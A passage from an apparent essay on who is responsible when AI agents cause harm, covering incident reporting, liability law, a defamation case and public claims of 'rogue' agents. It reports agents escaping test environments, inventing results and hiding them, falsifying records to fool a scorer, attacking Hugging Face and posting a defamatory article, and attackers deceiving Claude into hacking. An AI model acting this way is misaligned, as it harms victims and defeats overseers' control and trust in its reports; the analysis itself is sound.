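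The agency already expects more of organisations that run agents themselves, and its guide to managing them is *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*, a law firm's summary of the guide, reports that the agency wants an organisation to define and document its agent's level of autonomy. That documentation would help with the permissions and supervision entries when the organisation's own agent causes the breach, but not when a stranger's agent does.

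### Counting incidents across companies

Larger collections of incidents are starting to appear. In May 2026 METR published a report on agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escaping from test environments, inventing results and covering up what they had done.

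The number shows that there were many smaller incidents like the Hugging Face one. It doesn't show how common they are, because nobody knows how many runs went by without trouble or how many incidents the companies failed to notice. A total also doesn't distinguish an agent that invents a result under an impossible deadline from one that invents a result when it could have given an honest answer. If reports recorded the origin and permissions for each case, readers could separate the two and see whether incidents cluster around particular instructions.

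METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. Investigators would ask, among other things, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning changed, and whether training had rewarded similar behaviour. To answer these questions, the researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

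### The cost of longer forms

No regulator could ask for that much after every incident, and even a one-page record takes time that a security team would rather spend fixing the problem. People given a long form may fill it in carelessly or decide that their incident doesn't qualify.

Spain's figures suggest that the burden could be small if only serious cases required a full record. The agency received 217 breach notifications in January 2026, according to AEPD (2026). Organisations rated the consequences for the people affected as low in 129 of them and very high in two. Those two would justify a full record, while the rest could have just a few lines on whether an agent was running and whose it was. Early ratings can be wrong, so the form should be easy to reopen. Hugging Face, for example, was still working out whether the intruder had reached customer data when it published its first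 report.

It would also help if the victim and the operator filed separate reports under one incident number. A victim can describe what happened and when, but only the operator can supply the prompt, the settings and the messages. With separate reports, neither has to guess at the other's part, and a regulator can see where they disagree.

### Operators' motive to understate their part

Operators know the most about the human role in an incident and have the most to lose by reporting it. They can leave it out without lying. OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which it lists as impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The list comes from a chapter on model behaviour, and other chapters cover the missing monitors and the decision not to stop the run on June 27. But someone who filled in a short incident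 form from that sentence alone would leave out the staff.

Victims also have a motive to exaggerate, because a company that has just lost data may prefer to have been attacked by something unprecedented. That is a reason to ask victims for observations, such as the number and speed of actions, before asking what kind of attacker they think it was. The motive doesn't imply that Hugging Face exaggerated, and its description of the agents held up well.

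Questions about facts are harder to dodge than questions about responsibility. "Did people contribute to this incident?" invites a defensive answer, while "Were the usual safeguards on?" has a yes-or-no answer that can later be checked against a log. The crash-reporting order works similarly. An operator can still delete a log or leave a box blank, so the form should require a reason for every blank and state who other than the operator has checked the entry.

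Legal definitions can also let operators avoid reporting an incident. SB 53 mostly covers incidents in which someone is hurt or a catastrophic risk materializes, and the Hugging Face attack involved neither. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. ExploitGym tests hacking, and the agents falsified records to fool an automatic scorer, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether this provision applies. A duty to report whenever an agent left its permitted environment would leave much less to argue about, but it would also produce many more reports of trivial escapes.

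Aviation offers one way to make candour less risky. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents. A similar system for AI could protect an engineer who reports having let a run continue, while still holding the company responsible for the damage.

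## Deciding who is liable

A judge has to decide a claim even if the incident report lists the operator's instructions as "unknown", usually by asking which account is more likely than not to be true. Judges ask what each person did, knew and should have expected, and which of these matters most depends on the degree of involvement. They rarely have to decide whether the agent was autonomous.

### What a claimant would have to prove

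Most of the restaurant review that Marta's agent posted is opinion, which is hard to sue over in the United States. If the agent had also falsely stated in the review that the restaurant kept her deposit, the owner could sue for defamation, because that is a statement of fact.

If Marta dictated the sentence, her liability depends on what she knew or should have checked, and the agent matters no more than a typewriter. If she ordered a one-star review and the agent made up the deposit, she intended the attack but not the lie. Ayres and Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that this should seldom excuse her. Anyone who asks a language model for damaging material should expect it to invent some, so she had a duty to check the review before publishing it.

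In the cases of a topic suggestion, a persona or a goal, nobody intended an attack, so the owner would have to show negligence, meaning that a reasonable person in Marta's position would have foreseen this kind of harm and guarded against it. A hostile review is fairly easy to foresee when an agent with a review account is given a persona file about never letting a slight pass. It is harder to foresee when the agent is told "Get our deposit back tonight." A court would also consider how easy it would have been to take a precaution, and requiring approval for public posts usually takes one setting. The test is the same for open permission, but most of the evidence is in the settings.

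If the act was strictly unprompted and the persona file bland, the claim against Marta is at its weakest. The owner might then sue the developer, arguing that the model was a defective product. Ayres and Balkin think defective products are the right comparison for the designers of a model, because a model doesn't research a subject as a journalist does. They would require designers to choose training material with care, filter harmful output, test for risks and keep updating the system, and they would not accept a warning label as an excuse for careless design.

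The owner could also borrow a rule from employment law. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit within their assigned work, even if the employer was careful. Under the usual American test, this liability does not cover an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve the employer. The test is close to the distinction between goal framing and a strictly unprompted action. A review posted as leverage for the deposit serves Marta's purpose, while one posted after the new booking does not.

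American courts can apply this rule to software only by analogy, since the standard restatement of agency law treats a computer program as its user's tool. In July 2024, a California judge allowed claimants suing Workday, which sells hiring software, to argue that the company was the employer's agent. The ruling only let the case go ahead. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes the court as treating the screening software itself as the agent, which shows how easily the two meanings of the word get mixed up.

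Whatever the legal route, the claimant must normally show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Rerunning the agent with and without an input can help, because it gives an estimate of the share of harmful acts due to that input. "More likely than not" means a share above 50%, so the act must be more than twice as common with the input as without it. In the hypothetical reruns of Marta's agent, the persona line accounted for 75% of the hostile reviews, which would be enough. If the rates had been 40% with the line and 25% without it, the share would have been 37.5%, and the claim could fail even though the line made a hostile review more likely. American courts have used the same arithmetic in cases about toxic chemicals.

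### Contracts nobody read

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, covers automated contracts. Ayres and Balkin quote Connecticut's version, under which "a contract may be formed by the interaction of electronic agents" even if no person knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms.

If Marta's agent books a table and accepts an $80 no-show fee, she will probably owe the fee if she doesn't turn up. She can't object that she never saw the terms. The model law defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person's review, so the rule applies because no one supervised the booking.

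The rule has limits. Marta can still rely on fraud or mistake, for instance if the agent agreed to $8,000 for a pasta dinner and the restaurant must have noticed the mistake. The booking also has to be attributable to her. If the agent had followed an instruction that a stranger planted in an e-mail, she and the restaurant could reasonably dispute whether it was. But if she had privately told the agent to spend no more than $50, that $50 limit might not help her, because a business dealing with a representative can usually rely on the authority that person appears to have.

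### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, better known as AB 316, has applied since January 1, 2026. Anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by AI they "developed, modified, or used" may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This wording covers developers, framework makers and operators. The section also defines AI partly by its varying level of autonomy, so defendants can't use as an excuse a feature that helps bring a system under the law.

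The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had ever won with this defence. Its example of a failed attempt is Air Canada, whose chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could fly to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay and described the chatbot as a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

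The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill. They accepted its aim but feared that judges would refuse to hear any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025, and the final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

So Marta could not defend herself in California by saying that the agent acted by itself. But she could argue that no reasonable person would have expected the review, that the agent would have posted it without her persona file, or that the framework's default settings were to blame. Much of what people mean by "autonomous" can still be used as evidence that an act was unforeseeable. Judges will have to decide in each case whether "nobody could have predicted this" is a real argument about care or the banned defence reworded.

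The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. AB 316 removes a defense without creating a new claim, so the restaurant owner would still have to prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong.

### The EU's rules on defective software

The European Union has gone further with manufacturers in its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made the start a day earlier. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, as Product Law Perspective (2026) explains. Developers update AI products so often that lawyers will probably argue about which updates count.

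An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product even when it runs in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The preamble addresses autonomy almost directly by stating that a manufacturer "that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" stays liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

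A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state's law removes that defence. A developer whose own evaluations had shown the defective behaviour could hardly use this defence, so published test results could become evidence in court.

The directive also helps people who can't see inside the system. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can make the same presumption if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. A developer that has kept no logs may find this presumption difficult to rebut.

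The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, invasions of privacy or discrimination by themselves, and it does not list damage to reputation. The Casualty Actuarial Society mentions that OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. If a newly marketed agent did the same to a European, the directive would cover the lost data only if that person never used the inbox for work.

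Free and open-source software is also exempt if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. An open-source framework such as OpenClaw may therefore be exempt, while a company that builds it into a paid product is liable for its defects. Private operators like Marta are mostly outside the directive because it is aimed at businesses that make, import or sell products.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims against people who had used AI carelessly. It would have allowed courts to presume a link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system produced. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European who wants to sue an operator for negligence or defamation therefore still depends on national law, which differs from country to country.

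### Dividing fault by percentage

Blame can be shared between a person and a machine. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

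In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. It valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). Tesla owed only its own share:

- total compensation: $59 million + $70 million = $129 million
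- Tesla's share: 33% × $129 million = about $42.6 million
- with $200 million in punitive damages: about $242.6 million

McGee had settled separately and was not a defendant.

These percentages are different from the shares in a rerun test. McGee's distraction was a necessary cause of the crash, so its share under the rerun formula is 100%. The jury must have thought Tesla's design was also a cause, and if it was a necessary one, its share would be 100% too. Shares of fault, however, have to add up to 100%, because they compare how badly each party behaved. A researcher can estimate causal shares by rerunning a model, but a jury has to judge fault.

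Autopilot is a level 2 system, so the driver is supposed to watch the road at all times. The claimants argued that Tesla had made this unlikely by letting people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, checking poorly whether they were paying attention, and giving the system a name that exaggerated its abilities. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 commercial in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons".

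A similar argument could apply to the makers of AI agents. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command when shown a permission prompt. If an agent does damage after a tired user clicks "allow", the user is at fault, but a jury might also blame a developer that relied on prompts it knew people clicked through.

Tesla's supporters think the verdict holds manufacturers to too high a standard. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that McGee had overridden the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It also warns that companies will stop offering new features if they must pay whenever a reckless customer misuses one. The point about 2019 is serious because Florida judges a design by the technology of its time. But it doesn't answer the complaint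 that Tesla encouraged drivers to rely too much on Autopilot.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that Tesla shouldn't be punished when the driver was mainly responsible. But the percentages of fault compare Tesla with McGee, while punitive damages depended on whether Tesla's own conduct was intentional or grossly negligent. A party with a third of the fault can still have known that it was putting people in danger. Whether the evidence showed that Tesla knew this is now a question for the appeal.

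In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the net compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If net compensation means Tesla's share, the limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

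Who is injured can matter as much as how fault is divided. If McGee had been injured and had sued Tesla, he would have recovered nothing in most American states, because he was 67% at fault and they bar claimants who are mostly to blame. Under the new EU directive, a court could also reduce or refuse his claim because of his own fault, but it could not reduce a bystander's claim just because a driver was also at fault. On the Florida figures, a manufacturer would owe the victims the full $129 million and would have to recover what it could from others. That rule is much better for a victim when one of the people at fault is an operator nobody can find.

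### Decisions made "solely" by a machine

A jury can assign 33% of the liability, but some laws allow only a yes or a no. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

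Under 2018 guidance from European data protection authorities, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if the human involvement is only a token gesture, such as clicking a button at the end. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU closed another gap by holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a low score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. If the court had accepted that, the applicant might have had nobody to complain to, because the agency would have made no decision and the bank's decision would have involved a person.

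The court's reading was a sensible way to protect the applicant, but it strains the wording. The court kept "solely" by treating an earlier step, where no human was present, as the decision. It then asked whether the human at the later step relied on it "strongly", which is a matter of degree. That test is easy to apply to a lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score, but harder when the lender treats the score as one consideration among several.

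The UK changed its own version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the result. The UK also restricts solely automated decisions less than the EU does. Unless sensitive data is involved, an organisation may generally make them if it informs people, lets them respond and contest the result, and offers human intervention.

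A letting agency's AI agent might reject 300 applicants for flats. A clerk then reads the 20 closest cases, reverses four of them, and approves the other 280 rejections in a batch. The clerk's involvement is meaningful for the 20 and probably not for the 280. Any single answer to whether the process was automated would be wrong for one group or the other, so the agency needs a record for each decision.

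The British wording is an improvement because it focuses on what the person contributed. It is still a yes-or-no test, so two applicants whose files got slightly different amounts of attention may have different rights. Some threshold is hard to avoid when a law has to define who is entitled to a review, but it is less suited to deciding who should pay for damage, because courts can divide the cost.

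### Judging the people behind an agent by objective standards

Defamation of a public figure, some copyright penalties and most crimes depend on what someone knew or intended. If an agent has no intentions and its operator never saw what it did, a victim may find that nobody had the required state of mind. Ayres and Balkin want to stop people from escaping liability this way.

They propose two remedies, both borrowed from existing law, and neither would make the AI program a defendant. Courts would presume that the program intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law would require a human defendant to have acted knowingly or recklessly, courts would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program had taken reasonable care. If the law already demands more than reasonable care, as it does of a financial adviser who must put clients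 first, using an agent would not lower the standard.

They justify this by arguing that tests of actual knowledge exist largely to protect human freedom. People who fear being sued over an honest mistake may keep quiet about a politician, so American law makes public figures who sue for defamation prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A program has no freedom to protect, and fear of a lawsuit can't keep it quiet.

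This argument is persuasive about the program but less so about its operator, who can be frightened. Someone who uses an agent to publish criticism of a city government could lose protection that a person typing the same words would have. Ayres and Balkin limit the problem by keeping the ordinary rules, with some adjustments, for people who prompt a model and publish the result themselves, but the problem remains when an agent publishes text that no one has read.

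Gervais and Nay (2026) propose in *The Phantom Agent* that courts use a set of factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They cite experiments in which agents persist with goals and form strategies. Like Ayres and Balkin, they see no need to make the AI a legal person. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) summarises Shruti Rajagopalan's historical argument for caution about AI personhood. Legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace, but an AI agent can act without one.

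Strict liability would go further and make an operator or developer pay for harm however careful they had been, as the keeper of a tiger must. Victims would not need to reconstruct what a person had typed, which helps when the defendant holds all the logs. It would also affect how many agents people run. Suppose one agent in a thousand defames somebody each year despite every reasonable precaution. A careful company with 5,000 agents would then have about five victims a year. It would owe them nothing under a negligence rule, but under strict liability it would have to pay all five and might decide that some of the agents weren't worth running.

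The main objection is that operators would be liable for harm they could not have foreseen. This is often weaker than it looks in negligence cases, because a defendant has to foresee only the general kind of harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that developers should not escape liability merely because the precise route to an injury was novel or obscure. Anyone who read the persona file of Marta's agent could have predicted that it would attack some business, though nobody could have predicted which restaurant.

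The objection is stronger against strict liability. A hobbyist who leaves an agent on its default settings may not know what to guard against, while the developer has test results and can change the model. Making the hobbyist pay would do little to improve the model, and the victim might collect nothing if the hobbyist is uninsured. It makes more sense to hold developers and businesses strictly liable, since they can spread the cost through prices and insurance, and to judge private operators by whether they took reasonable care. The EU will have roughly that combination from December 9, though only for the kinds of damage its directive covers.

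### The MJ Rathbun article under each explanation

The attack on Scott Shambaugh is a good test of these rules because he set out several explanations for it. He thought the agent had most likely acted without instruction, with a persona file that either its operator (1-A) or the agent itself (1-B) had made combative. The other explanations were that the operator had ordered or approved the attack (2) or that a person posing as an agent had written it (3).

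Under all of them, Shambaugh would first need to show a false and damaging statement of fact. The claims that he was prejudiced and insecure may count as opinion. The invented details the article presented as fact are a better basis for a suit, if they were harmful enough.

What he has to prove depends on whether he is a public figure. A private person generally has to prove only that the publisher was negligent, but a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. A volunteer who maintains a software library is probably a private person, though a defendant could argue that he has a public role in disputes about that library. The table shows how much difference this makes under ordinary American law.

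| Explanation | What the court would mainly ask | If he is a private person | If he is a public figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-A: the operator wrote a combative persona | Was it careless to give an agent this file and let it publish unread? | A reasonable claim | Probably fails |
| 1-B: the agent made its own persona combative | Was it careless to let the agent edit the file and not check? | A weaker claim | Probably fails |
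| 2: the operator ordered the attack | Did the operator care whether it was true? | A strong claim | Could succeed |
| 2: the operator read and approved it | Did the operator have reason to doubt it? | A strong claim | Could succeed |
| 3: a person wrote it | What did the writer know? | A strong claim | Could succeed |

Under 1-A, much of the evidence of carelessness comes from the operator's own account. The operator had told the agent to blog about its dealings on GitHub and to respond without asking. Shambaugh writes on The Shamblog that, in this version, the article was a "predictable (even if unintended) consequence" of the set-up. The operator could reply that the file told the agent not to be an asshole and that agents with similar files rarely attack anyone. A rerun test would provide evidence on both arguments.

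Under 1-B, the carelessness is in how the operator supervised the agent. The operator didn't write the worst lines but ran an agent with an open invitation to rewrite its own file, apparently without checking the result. That is harder to call unreasonable, because the invitation came from OpenClaw's template and many operators have probably left it in. A court might assign some of the fault to the framework's makers, or to the company whose model generated the article.

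If the operator ordered the attack, the agent might still have invented the false details. Ayres and Balkin would find actual malice if the operator wrote a prompt meant to produce defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not the material was true. Under current law, Shambaugh would have to show that the operator at least recklessly ignored the risk that the details were false. If the operator only watched without intervening, the claim would look more like 1-A, with stronger evidence of carelessness.

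The public-figure rule therefore makes the biggest difference. An operator who never read the article can hardly have known it was false, so a public figure would probably lose under 1-A and 1-B. By Shambaugh's own odds, those two together are three times as likely as the rest. Ayres and Balkin's standard would remove most of this difference, because liability would depend on whether the operator had taken reasonable care.

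A private claimant may not need to prove which explanation is true. Shambaugh put the chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack at only 20%, far below "more likely than not", so a case that depended on either would fail on that evidence. But he could argue that the operator was at least negligent under every explanation.

Some other rules give the same result whichever of 1-A, 1-B and 2 is true. If the operator had to answer for the agent as an employer does for an employee, the operator would be liable in all three, because the article, a blog post about the agent's dealings on GitHub, was part of its assigned work. The operator would also be liable in all three under strict liability. The revised EU directive would not help Shambaugh in any of them, because it doesn't cover harm to reputation and doesn't apply to an agent already running in February 2026.

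If California law applied, AB 316 would stop the operator from arguing in its defense that the agent acted autonomously. This matters only under 1-A and 1-B, because in the other versions the agent did not act autonomously. The operator could still argue that the attack was unforeseeable, so its liability would still depend on which version is true, though less than it would without the ban.

Another claim would depend less on who started the attack. American law sometimes holds people liable for knowingly and unreasonably leaving defamatory material on property they control, though it is uncertain how far this applies to a website. The operator admits hearing about the complaints, and by Shambaugh's account the article stayed up after the apology and the agent kept running for six days. Once the operator understood what the article said, leaving it online was the operator's own choice.

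The Shamblog reproduces a later comment from the agent's GitHub account, which argued that blaming the operator was too simple. According to the comment, a boss can correct, retrain or dismiss a subordinate, but an operator can do little to an agent except add a note to its prompt. But an operator has more control over an agent than any employer has over an employee, because the operator can rewrite the agent's persona, take away its accounts or switch it off within minutes. If anything, that is a reason to hold operators to a higher standard.

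Under every explanation, Shambaugh's largest obstacle would be that he doesn't know who the operator is. He could sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order GitHub and the model companies to hand over account records, but this would be slow and might lead only to a false name. He has called for rules that make operators liable and agents traceable to their owners. A liability rule would not have helped him without a way to trace the agent to its owner.

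## Judging public claims that an agent acted alone

Most people who read that an AI agent acted by itself will never see its log or hear the evidence as jurors, so they have to decide from a headline how much to believe. Many have become suspicious. Their suspicion is sensible if it is well calibrated, meaning that their confidence in such claims matches how often the claims prove true. If a well-calibrated person gives each of a hundred claims a 75% chance of being true, about 75 of them should be true.

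The Brier score, named after a meteorologist who wanted to grade weather forecasts, is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and lower scores are better. Scott Shambaugh gave a 75% chance that MJ Rathbun attacked him without instruction, review or approval:

- if that is what happened, he scores (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625
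- if it isn't, he scores (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every claim, and someone who is always certain scores either 0 or 1. If three-quarters of such claims are true, always answering 75% gives an average score of about 0.19, while always answering 100% gives 0.25, the same as always answering 50%.

Shambaugh's claim can't be scored yet, because nobody has established what the operator did. Once that is known, it could be scored, since he stated what would make it true. Knowing the facts would not be enough to score the claim "the agent was autonomous," because two people might agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about whether the claim was true.

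### Three different doubts

People who doubt that an agent acted alone may think that a human secretly acted in its place, that a human set the agent up, or that machines cannot act independently at all. Payroll records or a message log might show that a human acted instead. Prompts and settings show how someone set the agent up. Probably no record could settle whether machines can act independently, because people who deny it are often making a point about what "independently" means.

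*When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of Moltbook, concludes that an agent there is "more like a programmable persona than an independent actor" because people write its files. That is a good reason to think humans set the agents up, but the study goes too far in adding that the human determines which topics an agent engages with. It also accepts that some operators give their agents a lot of latitude.

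The journalist Higgins (2026) expresses the broadest doubt in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, writing that AI cannot "take independent actions". Like the claim that nothing happens without human direction, this is either true of every agent or disproved by the island agents' unexpected trick with thrown blocks, depending on how one reads it.

### Human work sold as AI

Albert Saniger founded Nate in about 2018 and promoted it as a shopping app whose AI could complete a purchase on any retail site. He told investors that it worked "without human intervention", apart from some edge cases, and raised more than $40 million. In April 2025 prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre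 made the purchases by hand, and the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". These are allegations, and he is presumed innocent unless proven guilty.

Nate also had an internal dashboard that showed its automation rate. Prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to it and called the data a trade secret. An investor who insisted on seeing the dashboard would have learned far more than one who asked whether the app was fully automated. But Nate is a poor guide to claims in 2026, because agents can now do this kind of work and companies have less need to fake it.

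People can also be behind a supposed AI threat without any fraud. In August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware (software that locks up files and demands payment). Researchers at New York University, not a criminal gang, had built it to show that a language model could carry out a whole attack, as NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains. ESET replied that its samples were still the first known case.

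### The cyber campaign that was "80 to 90%" AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack roughly 30 companies and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them. The company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work independently.

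The same document describes fairly clearly what people did. They chose each target and told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms doing defensive tests. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. A person reviewed its findings and approved the break-in. People also authorised using stolen passwords to get further into the network, and decided which data to take. The break-ins therefore count as a direct command on the seven-point range, although Claude chose most of the technical means.

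The percentage depends on what one counts. "Tactical" work excludes choosing the targets, which people did every time. In Anthropic's example of finding and exploiting a weakness, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. The human's share of the working time was therefore about 3% if both took their shortest times, or 4% if both took their longest. Anthropic also estimated that people made four to six critical decisions per campaign. All of these figures could be correct, and a headline could use any of them.

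Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which came as fast as several per second, but it did not publish the calculation. Such speeds rule out a person typing each command, as with the fast-posting agents on Moltbook, but they don't show who decided what to do.

Several security researchers thought Anthropic had exaggerated. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler asked why models would obey attackers 90% of the time when everyone else had to put up with "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips". Kevin Beaumont said the attackers had invented nothing new. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa said that linking the stages of a complex attack without human checks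 was still difficult. She called the operation "a hybrid model", with an AI working under human direction.

Anthropic itself gave Tentler and Mitrokotsa some support by reporting that Claude sometimes invented findings and claimed to have passwords that didn't work. But their doubts about what AI could do became much less plausible in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents linked the stages of an attack on Hugging Face with no person known to have approved any stage. Those were newer models, so this doesn't confirm Anthropic's percentage for 2025. The low success rate, which Ars Technica also raised, is evidence of how well the attacks worked, not of who carried them out.

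Mitrokotsa's "hybrid model" is a good description of what Anthropic reported. Much of the disagreement was about whether to call that autonomous. Live Science found that most of the experts were worried either way, because even partial automation makes spying cheaper.

### How the doubts have fared

| Case | What people said first | What came out later | Which doubt held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate, from 2018 | The app buys things "without human intervention" | Prosecutors allege that contractors did nearly everything | A human secretly did it, if the allegations are true |
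| PromptLock, August 2025 | The first known AI-powered ransomware | University researchers had built it as a prototype | A human set it up |
| Cyber campaign, November 2025 | AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work | People chose the targets and approved the main steps, which Anthropic had reported from the start | A human set it up |
| Moltbook, January 2026 | Agents founded religions and turned against humanity | Some viral posts were fake and people could post as agents; the origin of most themes is uncertain | A human secretly did it, for some posts; a human set it up, for many more |
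| MJ Rathbun, February 2026 | Probably no human told the agent to attack | The operator admitted to loose supervision and a standing order to blog, but denied ordering the attack | A human set it up; a secret order remains possible |
| Anthropic's tests, July 2026 | Claude models attacked real systems that they took for simulations | Prompts had wrongly stated that there was no internet access; Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about what the models believed | A human set it up |
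| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked another company | About 700 agents took part; staff had switched off safeguards and missed warnings | A human set it up |
| UK AISI's tests, July 2026 | "Unprompted" attacks on real people | Agents devised the deception to complete a task that staff had set | A human set it up |

The explanation "a human set it up" holds up well in this table partly because it is true of every agent. It is informative only when it comes with details, such as an impossible task or a combative persona file. The belief that machines can't act independently doesn't appear in the last column. It was wrong several times if it means that agents never take steps nobody asked for, and no case could test it if it is meant as a definition.

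The suspicion that a human was secretly behind an agent's actions was least plausible for the summer 2026 incidents. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* mentions commentators who suspected a publicity stunt. Haggstrom writes in *Going rogue* that after he criticised a robotics professor for suggesting this, an academic computer scientist wrote to him to defend the idea. But Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days before OpenAI said the agents were its own, and outside researchers later read many of the agents' records. A stunt would also have required the victim's help and made OpenAI look careless.

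First accounts can also be accurate but misleading. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) reported that two models were responsible. A month later, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted the 700 agents with an earlier impression of "one or two". One model can run any number of agents, so the first report's count of two models was still correct. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* attributes about 95% of the agents to a single unreleased model.

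These eight cases were chosen because they are famous, so they can't provide a base rate, meaning how often claims of this kind are true in general. A sceptic who put the chance of a secret human at 90% in every case would score 0.01 on Nate, if the allegations are true, and 0.81 on Hugging Face. The same sceptic can therefore look wise or foolish depending on which examples are chosen. Exposed frauds and runaway agents also get far more coverage than the thousands of dull claims that nobody investigates, such as that an agent sorted an inbox overnight.

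A fair test would draw claims at random, ask people for probabilities before anybody investigated, and then open the logs.

### The dispute over "rogue" agents

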